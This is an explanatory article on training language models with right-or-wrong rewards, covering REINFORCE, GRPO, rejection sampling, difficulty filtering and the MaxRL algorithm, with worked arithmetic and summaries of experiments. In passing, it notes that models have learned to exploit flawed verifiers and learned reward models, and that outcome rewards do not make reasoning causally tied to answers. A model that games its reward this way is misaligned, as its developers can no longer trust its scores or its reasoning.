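# Reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong outcomes: what it optimises, what it implicitly favours and what it fails to teach

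## Training on right-or-wrong feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a score, and its parameters are then updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The coarsest score is a binary outcome reward, which is 1 if the finished attempt passes a check and 0 if it does not, with no reward for the steps in between. When developers train language models this way, they usually call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It produced many of the "reasoning" models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

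RLVR is part of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a network they have already trained to predict an enormous quantity of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes three common post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLVR, which suits tasks with factually correct answers, such as mathematics and code. In work on RLVR, "base model" often means the model at the start of reinforcement learning, even if it has already had some fine-tuning.

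The method is now routine. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for post-training large reasoning models, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes it similarly for mathematical and logical reasoning. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation from teacher models. DeepSeek claims no new training algorithm and credits essentially all of its post-training gains to more and better tasks, each consisting of a problem, an environment to work in and a system for verifying the result. Companies that keep their models closed publish much less about their methods, so more of the detailed evidence comes from developers like DeepSeek.

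### The training loop

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, argue that the many published algorithms are variations on one short loop. Spelled out a little further than they do, it runs:

1. Draw a problem from a collection.
2. Sample N complete attempts at it from the current model. Each complete attempt is a rollout.
3. Run the verifier, an automatic check, on every rollout and record a 1 or a 0.
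4. Turn these marks into advantages. A rollout's advantage is the signed weight it will carry in the update, usually its reward compared with the rewards of the other rollouts on the same problem.
5. Adjust the model's parameters so that rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so.

The loop then repeats with the adjusted model. The attempts in step 2 differ because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a probability distribution over rollouts for a given problem.

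DeepSeek trained an earlier model, R1-Zero, on 32 questions per step, with 16 rollouts per question. The whole run took 10,400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), or about 5.3 million rollouts.

The form of a rollout depends on the task. In the maze experiments of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small network receives a 17-by-17 grid, cell by cell, with each cell marked as wall, path, start or goal. Its rollout is a list of moves (right, right, down and so on) ending with a stop signal. A verifier for such a task only needs to replay the moves and check that they lead from start to goal without crossing a wall. A maze may have several valid routes, and any of them counts as correct.

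For a programming problem, the rollout is the program and any reasoning the model wrote before it. The verifier runs unit tests, which are small cases with known correct results. In DeepSeek's newer coding tasks, the model works inside an existing software project over many steps. The tests cover both the behaviour the change should repair and the behaviour it should leave intact, and a rollout that crashes its environment counts as a failure.

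In mathematics, the rollout is a chain of reasoning followed by a final answer in an agreed place, such as a box. A program called a verifier extracts the answer and compares it with the reference. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the standard rule, which gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A sensible comparison accepts 0.5 where the reference has 1/2. The verifier checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. Verifiers make mistakes, some of which training can exploit, but the arithmetic is easiest to follow with a perfect one.

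### Pass rate, pass@k and the objective

Fix a problem x and a policy. The pass rate p is the probability that one rollout on x earns a 1. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts does. All k fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so for a single problem

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.

With p = 0.25, pass@4 is about 0.68.

Researchers usually report both numbers as averages over a set of problems, and models with the same average pass rate can differ in average pass@k. Suppose one model has a pass rate of 0.25 on each of two problems, and another has 0.5 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 0.25, but average pass@4 is 0.68 for the first model and 0.47 for the second, because retrying doesn't help on a problem whose pass rate is zero. Pass@k with a large k therefore measures roughly how many problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1, which is the pass rate, measures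 how reliably it solves them.

The standard training objective is the expected reward. Since the reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward on one problem is the pass rate p, so the objective is the average of p over the problems in the collection.

### From a mark to an update

Raising p requires its gradient, the direction in which to shift the model's parameters so that p grows fastest. Deep learning normally obtains gradients by tracing how a tiny change in each intermediate number would alter the final result. This tracing fails at the verifier because a move can't change from "left" to "right" by a tiny amount, and the mark jumps from 0 to 1 instead of rising gradually as a route improves.

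Adding up every possible rollout exactly is not a practical alternative either, because a route of twenty moves, each in one of four directions, already allows more than a trillion sequences.

The usual escape is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Write π(z) for the probability that the policy produces rollout z on the problem, r(z) for its mark, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The pass rate is the total probability of the rollouts that pass:

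p = Σ π(z) r(z)

The mark of a given rollout does not depend on the parameters, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

∇p = Σ r(z) ∇π(z)

By the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log π(z) = ∇π(z) / π(z). Substituting gives

∇p = Σ π(z) r(z) ∇log π(z) = E[ r(z) ∇log π(z) ]

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own rollouts, so we can estimate it by drawing N rollouts, multiplying each one's mark by the gradient of its log-probability, and taking the mean. The log-probability of a rollout is easy to differentiate because the network computes the probability of every token it writes. The verifier only supplies the mark, so we don't need to differentiate the verifier.

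A model trained this way can learn only from what it happens to try. If every rollout on a problem fails, the gradient estimate is zero, even if some rollouts came close. With a pass rate of 1 in 100, sixteen rollouts all fail about 85% of the time. Davis and Recht say that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the algorithm will get training started.

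Raw REINFORCE is also noisy. On a problem with a pass rate of 0.9 it pushes up nine rollouts in ten at full strength and ignores the failure, which is the more informative event. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline b from each reward. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged provided that b does not depend on the rollout whose reward it adjusts, because then

E[ b ∇log π(z) ] = b Σ ∇π(z) = b ∇(Σ π(z)) = b ∇1 = 0.

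The probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so their total has no gradient.

An obvious choice for b is the group's mean reward, which estimates the pass rate. Strictly, this breaks the condition, because the mean includes each rollout's own reward. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this by comparing each rollout with the average of the others, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a short proof that it is unbiased. However, *Dr. Kernel* (2026) shows that including a rollout's own reward only scales the expected gradient by 1 - 1/N, which amounts to a slightly smaller step size as long as N is the same for every problem.

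### One group of four attempts

Suppose a model makes four attempts at one maze, and only the first reaches the goal.

| Attempt | What happens | Reward | Minus the group mean | Minus the mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reaches the goal | 1 | +0.75 | +1 |
| B | walks into a wall at once | 0 | -0.25 | -1/3 |
| C | stops one cell short of the goal | 0 | -0.25 | -1/3 |
| D | ends in a dead end | 0 | -0.25 | -1/3 |

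Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 from each reward gives the centred advantages, +0.75 for the success and -0.25 for each failure. The last column holds the leave-one-out values. Multiplying them by 1 - 1/N, which is 3/4 here, gives the centred advantages in the column before it.

Attempt C gets the same score as attempt B, though a person would surely mark them differently. The update doesn't distinguish between the steps within an attempt either. In the standard implementation that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes, every token of a rollout has the same advantage, so if attempt A took a detour and came back, the tokens in the detour also receive +0.75.

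Training gets information about individual steps only by comparing attempts. Suppose A and C share their first ten moves and the other two attempts differ from the first move. The shared moves receive +0.75 from A and -0.25 from C, a net push of +0.5 that makes them more likely. If all four attempts begin with the same move, the pushes on that move add up to zero, so the group provides no evidence about it. If every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the centred advantages are zero and the group changes nothing.

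The training of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash centres rewards within groups this way. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and many later models, also divides the centred rewards by their standard deviation, which changes how much each problem counts.

### Two other ways to teach a model

Supervised fine-tuning uses nearly the same update, but it raises the log-probability of a worked solution that somebody supplies. Davis and Recht observe that reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning in which the model generates its own examples. Supervised fine-tuning needs worked solutions, but many mazes and mathematics problems come with only a way to check the result, as the plain-language summary of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is used where no check exists. People compare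 pairs of outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. This method covers tone and helpfulness, but the predictions can be wrong. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the language model's developers chose RLVR because every one of their training problems allowed a programmatic check, so they could avoid a reward model whose noise might swamp the training signal. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them. It did use them for R1's general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage.

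### What the reward leaves open

A binary outcome reward specifies very little about how a model should behave. The rest depends on the algorithm, the base model, chance in sampling, or the details of the verifier. These factors produce implicit preferences, which are tendencies that training strengthens even though the reward does not require them. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the model wants anything.

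The verifier marks rollouts on one problem at a time, so its marks leave open whether a gain on a hard problem is worth more than an equal gain on an easy one. Averaging the pass rates treats the two gains as equal, but that is a choice about the objective. Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms maximise some other increasing function of the pass rate. The choice of function would not change the goal if there were only one problem, or if the model could reach a pass rate of 1 on every problem. Real training runs stop well short of that, so the choice can affect which problems a model has learned by the time training ends.

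Right-or-wrong feedback also doesn't distinguish between correct solutions to the same problem. If two routes lead to the goal, a policy that always takes the left one, one that always takes the right one and one that chooses at random all have a pass rate of 1. More generally, Davis and Recht state that any policy that places all its probability on correct answers is optimal. The reward can't determine which of these policies a training run arrives at.

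Right-or-wrong feedback also does not distinguish between habits that score equally well, such as which language a model reasons in, how long it reasons, or whether its reasoning has much to do with its answer. R1-Zero's chains of thought sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which an answer check does not penalise. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance. The reward for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also includes a penalty on reasoning tokens, which weakens as the user requests more effort, so it is no longer purely 0 or 1. Developers can add such terms for habits they notice and can measure, but it is harder to tell whether the reasoning matters to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested the link between reasoning and answers by cutting reasoning chains short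 and measuring how far the predicted answers shifted, and by asking a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. The paper concludes that rewarding outcomes is not enough to make reasoning verifiable or causally important.

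## How the update divides effort between easy and hard problems

GRPO takes the centred advantages from the maze example, +0.75 for the success and -0.25 for each failure, and divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43, so the advantages become about +1.73 and -0.58. (Software that uses N - 1 instead of N in the standard deviation gives +1.5 and -0.5.)

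| Rewards in the group | Centred advantages: success, failure | GRPO advantages: success, failure | GRPO multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.75, -0.25 | +1.73, -0.58 | 2.31 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.50, -0.50 | +1.00, -1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.25, -0.75 | +0.58, -1.73 | 2.31 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards scales every update within the group by the same factor, but the factor varies between problems. With four rollouts, it is about 15% larger for a group with one success or one failure than for an evenly split group. The difference grows with group size. With sixteen rollouts, the factor is 4.1 for one success and 2 for eight. The division therefore moves effort from some problems to others, because the factor depends on how many rollouts passed. If it were the same for every group, it would only make the steps larger.

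### From an advantage formula to an objective

Davis and Recht show where this shift leads. With binary rewards, many common algorithms follow, on average, the gradient of

J = the average over problems of h(p)

where h is an increasing function of the pass rate. The advantage formula determines which function it is.

To see how, pick one rollout out of N and let s be the number of successes among the other N - 1. Write b_s for the advantage this rollout receives if it passes and a_s for the advantage it receives if it fails. We can split this into a_s, which the rollout receives either way, and an extra b_s - a_s, which it receives only if it passes. The first part is a baseline that doesn't depend on the rollout's own reward, so it drops out of the expected gradient. The second part is an ordinary REINFORCE term multiplied by b_s - a_s, so its expected value is (b_s - a_s) ∇p. Since s varies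 by chance from group to group, we average over it:

expected update = w(p) ∇p

w(p) = Σ (b_s - a_s) C(N - 1, s) p^s (1 - p)^(N - 1 - s)

The sum runs from s = 0 to N - 1, and C(N - 1, s) is the number of ways to choose which s of the other rollouts pass. The weight function w(p) is the factor by which an algorithm multiplies the gradient of p on a problem with pass rate p. By the chain rule, the gradient of h(p) is h′(p) ∇p, so the update follows the gradient of the function h whose derivative is w.

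Designers who choose an advantage formula also choose an objective, as Davis and Recht point out, although the usual justification for the formula is that it reduces noise. Designers can also work backwards from a particular smooth h. If they set b_s - a_s equal to h′(s / (N - 1)), the algorithm's true objective will approach h as the groups get larger.

### The objectives behind three common algorithms

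Under REINFORCE, the advantage is the reward, so the gap b_s - a_s is always 1, which gives w(p) = 1 and h(p) = p. A leave-one-out baseline doesn't change the gap.

Rejection sampling draws N rollouts, discards the failures and averages ∇log π over the successes. If there are no successes, it skips the problem. When K rollouts pass, each of them therefore counts N/K times as much as it would under REINFORCE. From the point of view of one passing rollout K is s + 1, so the gap is N / (s + 1), and the sum simplifies to

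w(p) = (1 - (1 - p)^N) / p

The numerator is pass@N. As N grows, it approaches 1 for any problem the model can solve at all, so the weight approaches 1/p and h approaches log p, the log-likelihood of success. Davis and Recht also describe a version whose objective is exactly log p. It samples until it has collected a fixed number of correct answers, which takes an average of 100 attempts per correct answer at a pass rate of 0.01.

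For GRPO, the simplest case is a very large group, in which the mean reward is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 - p)). The gap between the advantages of a success and a failure is then

w(p) = 1 / √(p(1 - p))

and the function with this slope is h(p) = 2 arcsin √p. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Making that constant larger pulls h back towards a straight line. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give a function close to the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 - p)).

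### Weights at three pass rates

| Objective | h(p) | w(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 1 / √(p(1 - p)) | about 10 | 2 | about 10 |
| Log-likelihood | log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

The log-likelihood objective weights a problem solved once in a hundred attempts 50 times as heavily as one solved half the time. GRPO weights it about 5 times as heavily.

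Real groups are much smaller than the table assumes, and this weakens the emphasis on hard problems considerably. Putting actual group sizes into the sum for w(p) gives:

| Algorithm | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Rejection sampling, 4 rollouts | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| Rejection sampling, 16 rollouts | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.01 |

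With four rollouts per problem, GRPO weights all problems almost equally, so it behaves much like REINFORCE with a step about 1.7 times as large. With sixteen, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, it weights the hard problem about twice as heavily as the middling one. Group size limits these weights because a lone success among N rollouts receives an advantage of √(N - 1), and no problem's average weight can exceed that. Under rejection sampling, the limit is N.

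These averages also don't show how unevenly the effort is spread across groups. At a pass rate of 0.01, most groups of sixteen contain no success, so nearly all of the weight of 3.7 comes from the occasional group with a single success, which gets an advantage of 3.9.

### Why GRPO's weight rises again near a pass rate of 1

Rewards vary just as little in a group where nearly every attempt passes as in one where nearly every attempt fails, so dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the update equally for both. In the four-rollout table, a lone failure receives -1.73 and a lone success receives +1.73. GRPO therefore emphasises nearly solved problems as much as hard ones. Log-likelihood emphasises only the hard ones, because its weight, 1/p, falls steadily to 1 as the pass rate p rises.

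*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that when a dataset contains many very easy problems, the rise may contribute to a fall in pass@k at large k, a known side effect of training. The paper does not test this. Extra weight on nearly solved problems can still help, because raising the pass rate from 0.99 to 0.999 removes nine in ten failures, which matters a great deal to someone who relies on a single attempt.

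### The weight is only part of the update

The weight multiplies ∇p, and ∇p is itself small for problems at both extremes. Write g₊ for the average of ∇log π over correct rollouts and g₋ for the average over incorrect ones. Because the overall average of ∇log π is zero,

∇p = p(1 - p) (g₊ - g₋)

The factor p(1 - p) is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a pass rate of 0.01 or 0.99. Intuitively, a small change to a model that almost always fails at a problem still leaves it almost always failing.

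The simplest example is a problem whose pass rate depends on a single parameter θ through the logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^(-θ)). Here g₊ - g₋ is exactly 1, and the size of the expected update is w(p) times p(1 - p):

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

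GRPO's weight is smallest at 0.5, yet its update is largest there. Only the log-likelihood objective makes its largest updates on the hardest problems.

Measurements on a real network show the same pattern. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained image classifiers, counting the correct class as a success, and measured the length of the gradient for each of 1,000 images after 1,500 training steps. With GRPO, gradients were longest for images with pass rates near 0.5 and very short for very hard images. With ordinary log-likelihood training, the hardest images had the longest gradients. The sampling-based algorithms used 131,072 rollouts per image, so these measurements are close to the large-group limit and leave out most of the noise in a normal training run.

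In a language model, g₊ - g₋ also differs from problem to problem. It depends on how differently the model writes its correct and incorrect attempts, and on how easily its parameters can separate them. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026), a theoretical paper without training runs, includes a separate term for this sensitivity on each problem. The model may hardly improve on a heavily weighted problem with low sensitivity.

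### Choosing which groups enter the update

Developers can also set priorities before any advantage formula applies, by choosing which problems to train on. They often drop groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed, and keep sampling until the batch is full again. With a purely binary reward, this doesn't change how the expected update divides between problems. The dropped groups had zero advantages, so replacing them increases every problem's expected contribution by the same factor. This makes the update stronger and steadier but requires more sampling.

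A narrower filter does change which problems get priority. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) kept only problems whose observed pass rate fell within a chosen band, such as 0.3 to 0.7. With sixteen rollouts, this band requires five to eleven successes. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.01 would qualify less than once in a million sets of sixteen, so its weight is effectively zero.

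Their argument for the middle of the range starts from a KL penalty of strength β, which discourages the policy from moving away from the model at the start of training. They measure how much the model can learn from a problem by the KL divergence between the starting policy and the best policy under that penalty, which is a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. They state that this divergence is at least p(1 - p) / (2β²), a lower bound that peaks at p = 0.5.

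That expression is a good approximation when β is large, but it isn't a lower bound in general. For β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the exact formula in the same paper gives a distance of about 4.3, but the supposed lower bound is 12.5. At p = 0.1 the exact distance rises to 6.7, so with a weak penalty the paper's own measure favours harder problems than its conclusion does. The factor p(1 - p) in the gradient is a simpler reason to expect fast progress at intermediate pass rates, and it applies even without a KL penalty.

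The experiments stand apart from the proof. Bae and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on mathematics problems, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Groups kept | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| All except the uniformly right or wrong | 27.3% | 39.9% |
| Observed pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1% | 41.8% |

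The gain from the narrow band appears at both sizes. Dropping only the uniform groups made little difference, although the 3B figure is uncertain because the five scores listed for that run average 28.1, not 27.3.

Other results from the same experiment suggest caution about small differences. Dropping only the all-wrong groups from the 3B run gave 24.9%, and dropping only the all-right ones gave 24.2%, both worse than plain GRPO. These drops are hard to explain if the removed groups carried almost no signal. Some may have carried more, because the training reward also included terms for format and language, and chance variation between runs may account for the rest. The 3B model's scores on AIME, the hardest benchmark, also seem to move in steps of 3.3 points, which would be one question out of thirty.

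The filter improves overall accuracy despite excluding the hardest problems, partly because Bae and colleagues remeasure difficulty at every step with the current model. The problems they selected stayed at an average pass rate near 0.5 for the model in training, while the initial model's pass rate was progressively lower on later selections. Practice on middling problems was raising the pass rates of other problems until they entered the selected range, which can only happen because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Filters based on fixed difficulty estimates lack this adjustment, and those in the experiment reached at most 28.4%.

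The narrow bands require many rollouts. With a band from 0.4 to 0.6, the 3B model passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates. But so many groups failed to qualify that filling each batch could take much longer, and total training time increased.

### Removing the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, which they call a difficulty bias. Reinforcement learning often normalises advantages, but usually across a whole batch, which scales every question by the same factor, whereas GRPO normalises each question separately. The resulting weighting is a bias if the goal is to maximise the average pass rate, but not if the goal is to maximise the average of arcsin √p.

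Their variant, Dr. GRPO, keeps the centred rewards but removes the division by the standard deviation, which restores w(p) = 1 up to a constant. It also removes the division by the length of each response. In the comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the variant produced much shorter incorrect answers and maintained accuracy. Because Liu and colleagues made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation, and the length correction is an obvious explanation for the shorter answers. The result does suggest that this model could be trained without GRPO's extra weight on extreme problems with no visible loss of accuracy.

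### Whether the choice of h matters

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h over the identity, h(p) = p. They argue that every increasing h has the same optimum if the model is expressive enough to solve every problem and training finds the global maximum. They compare the debate over REINFORCE and GRPO to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which usually lead to similar results given enough data. They accept that h may affect the path of optimisation, and they expect the best choice to depend on the context.

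Both conditions in this argument fail in practice. Suppose first that a small network can't solve everything, and that its best options on two problems are pass rates of 0.95 and 0.01, or of 0.60 and 0.33. The identity ranks the first pair higher because its average pass rate is 0.48, against 0.465 for the second. GRPO's arcsine and the logarithm both rank the second pair higher, so the choice of function now changes the goal itself.

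The second condition fails because training stops early. In the one-parameter logistic example, we can calculate how long a steady climb along the expected gradient takes, in arbitrary units of time:

| Objective | From p = 0.01 to 0.5 | From p = 0.5 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 108 | 108 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 20 | 20 |
| Log-likelihood | 5.6 | 103 |

A larger step size would shorten every time in a row by the same factor, so the times can be compared reliably within a row but not between rows. REINFORCE and GRPO each take as long to raise a hard problem to a middling pass rate as to raise a middling problem to nearly 1, while log-likelihood does the first about 18 times faster than the second. All three eventually reach a pass rate of 1, but if training stops early, the method affects which problems remain unsolved.

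In the image classification experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, an untrained classifier picks the right class about once in a thousand attempts. Log-likelihood training improved steadily from there, but REINFORCE made no real progress, and its pass rates were still below 0.003 after 1,500 steps. A poorly chosen step size is an unlikely explanation, because the paper tested eight from 0.001 to 1.0 and 0.1 generally worked well for every objective. This is an extreme case. The paper acknowledges that a pretrained model starts with higher pass rates, and that REINFORCE does produce usable gradients there. In the paper's maze and mathematics runs, an objective close to log-likelihood also did better than GRPO.

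This doesn't make the logarithm the right choice in general. Zheng asks which weighting most improves a given evaluation metric in one small step of fixed length, using a simplified model where problems don't share parameters. In that model, the best weight is proportional to the metric's slope. For the average pass rate, the slope is constant, which favours REINFORCE and supports Davis and Recht's preference for the identity. For pass@k, the slope is k(1 - p)^(k - 1), so hard problems get more weight.

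Over a long run, though, a rule that always takes the largest immediate gain undervalues work on hard problems. Training on a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 brings almost no immediate improvement, but it moves the problem to where ∇p is larger and later steps achieve more. But weighting hard problems more heavily makes the update noisier, because it then depends on a few lucky successes. Zheng shows that this noise grows as the weighting shifts towards low pass rates, so how heavily a run can weight hard problems depends partly on how many rollouts it draws.

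## Maximising the likelihood of success instead of the success rate

How much a training run can favour hard problems depends on how many rollouts it draws, and the MaxRL algorithm makes use of this. Fahim Tajwar, Guanning Zeng and colleagues introduced it in February 2026 in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. MaxRL is designed to maximise the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself, and it approximates that objective more closely as the number of rollouts per problem grows. It requires changing one line of existing training code.

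The argument for the logarithm comes from supervised learning. An image classifier assigns a probability to every label, and training raises the logarithm of the probability of the label that a person supplied. This is maximum likelihood training. A model that reasons before it answers also assigns a probability to the right answer, but only indirectly. That probability is the total over all the chains of reasoning that end in the right answer, which is the pass rate p. MaxRL's developers argue that people maximise p instead of log p only because nobody can compute and differentiate that total directly, and REINFORCE offers a way round the difficulty. (Guu and colleagues had already compared the two objectives in 2017, for models that turn instructions into programs.)

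### Expanding the logarithm

For any p above zero, the standard series for the logarithm expresses log p in terms of (1 - p)^k, the probability that k attempts all fail:

log p = -(1 - p) - (1 - p)²/2 - (1 - p)³/3 - ... = -Σ (1 - p)^k / k

The first term is p - 1. The constant does not affect the gradient, so maximising this term alone is the same as maximising the expected reward. In this sense, ordinary reinforcement learning is a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood.

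The first term of the series approximates log p well for easy problems and poorly for hard ones. When the pass rate p is 0.9, log p is -0.105 and the first term is -0.100. When p is 0.01, log p is -4.61 but the first term is only -0.99, and the first sixteen terms sum to -3.23.

The gradient has a neat form. Since pass@k is 1 - (1 - p)^k, its gradient is k(1 - p)^(k - 1) ∇p. Dividing by k gives exactly the gradient of the k-th term in the series, so

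∇log p = Σ (1/k) ∇pass@k = (1 + (1 - p) + (1 - p)² + ...) ∇p

Likelihood training therefore pushes up pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on together, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. At a pass rate of 0.5, the terms in the last bracket are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2, so half of the gradient comes from pass@1. At a pass rate of 0.01, the terms shrink so slowly that they add up to 100, so an algorithm that keeps only the first term, pass@1, loses 99% of the gradient.

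Nobody can estimate infinitely many terms from a finite number of rollouts. If we stop after T terms, the bracket becomes

w(p) = (1 - (1 - p)^T) / p

With T = 1 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as T grows it approaches the likelihood weight, 1/p.

### Averaging over the successes

There is no need to estimate each pass@k separately. The gradient of log p is ∇p / p. REINFORCE gives the numerator as the average of r(z) ∇log π(z) over all rollouts, and the denominator is the average of r(z). Their ratio is the average of ∇log π(z) over the successful rollouts alone:

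∇log p = E[ ∇log π(z) | z passes ]

This leads back to rejection sampling, which averages ∇log π over the K of N rollouts that pass and skips the problem if K is 0. REINFORCE without a baseline adds up the same K gradients but divides by N instead of K.

To find what the procedure optimises, consider the groups with at least one success. The passing rollouts are fair draws from the model's successful rollouts, so their average gradient equals ∇log p in expectation. Such groups occur with probability pass@N, and all others contribute zero. The expected update is therefore

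pass@N × ∇log p = ((1 - (1 - p)^N) / p) ∇p

which is the likelihood series stopped at T = N.

Davis and Recht's framework gives the same weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* adds the result that the finite-N procedure exactly optimises a truncated likelihood, a baseline to reduce the procedure's noise, and experiments.

Raising the number of rollouts, N, from 16 to 128 gives REINFORCE a less noisy estimate of the same gradient. For MaxRL it also changes the objective, because the weight on a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 rises from 15 to 72, out of a possible 100.

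### The one-line change

An average over one or two successes is noisy. MaxRL reduces the noise by subtracting the average of ∇log π over all N rollouts, which is zero in expectation. After this subtraction, each rollout's advantage is

(reward - group mean) / group mean

so the code divides the centred rewards by their mean, where GRPO divides them by their standard deviation. For the maze group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the centred advantages of +0.75 and -0.25 become +3 and -1. With two successes out of four they are +1 and -1, and with three they are +1/3 and -1. Every failure in a mixed group gets -1, and the successes share an equal positive total. A lone failure among successes thus gets no special emphasis, whereas GRPO gives it -1.73.

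When all N rollouts fail, the group mean is zero, so the formula divides by zero. Strictly, the baseline should still apply, giving every rollout in the group an advantage of -1 and lowering its probability. MaxRL skips these groups instead, which its developers found simpler and better in practice.

Skipping all-failure groups slightly changes the objective. For a single rollout, failures contribute -∇p to the expected value of ∇log π, because passes contribute ∇p and the total is zero. The other N - 1 rollouts all fail with probability (1 - p)^(N - 1), so subtracting the baseline in all-failure groups would add (1 - p)^(N - 1) ∇p to the expected update. Skipping those groups leaves out the last of the N terms in the likelihood weight, so the practical algorithm corresponds to T = N - 1.

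The difference is small unless the group is tiny. With sixteen rollouts, the weight at a pass rate of 0.01 drops from 14.9 to 14.0. With two rollouts, T is 1, so MaxRL has the same expected update as REINFORCE.

The baseline is not guaranteed to reduce the noise, since K depends on every rollout in the group. The developers measured gradient variance on mazes and on two sets of mathematics problems, with between 4 and 128 rollouts per problem, and the baseline reduced it in each case. The reduction mattered most at low rollout counts.

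### Image classification as a check

The developers first tried MaxRL on image classification, which doesn't need it because a classifier computes the probability of each label directly. Exact likelihood training is therefore available for comparison. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection for 20 epochs (passes through the data), sampling labels from the network as if they were rollouts.

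REINFORCE barely improved. GRPO improved with more rollouts but remained behind exact training. MaxRL closely matched exact training with at least 1,024 rollouts per image. That number is plausible given the weight formula. At the untrained network's pass rate of 0.001, the full likelihood weight is 1,000, and MaxRL with 1,024 rollouts reaches a weight of about 640.

The same experiment included the objective h(p) = √p. Its weight, 1/(2√p), resembles GRPO's on hard problems but keeps falling as the pass rate approaches 1. It did better than GRPO but worse than MaxRL, even when MaxRL had 128 times fewer rollouts. This ordering is consistent with GRPO's extra weight on nearly solved problems doing some harm, but the evidence is indirect because the weights for √p and GRPO also differ by a factor of two in overall scale.

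### A million mazes

The maze experiments used one million different generated 17-by-17 mazes for training and 256 others for testing. The model was a small transformer with about 3 million parameters. It first learned from worked solutions for 1,500 steps, so that it could solve at least some mazes, and then went through 9,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 256 mazes per step. Each run used a different number of rollouts per maze, from 4 to 128.

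They compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline that gave advantages of +1 and -1/3 in the group of four. RLOO with 128 rollouts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4 at every value of k they measured, even though the RLOO run used about 295 million rollouts in total and the MaxRL run about 9 million. GRPO with 128 rollouts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 16.

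Training took 9,000 steps of 256 mazes, or 2.3 million draws from a set of one million, so each maze must have appeared about twice. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless describes this as training without repeated data. There was still very little repetition, and it applied to all three methods.

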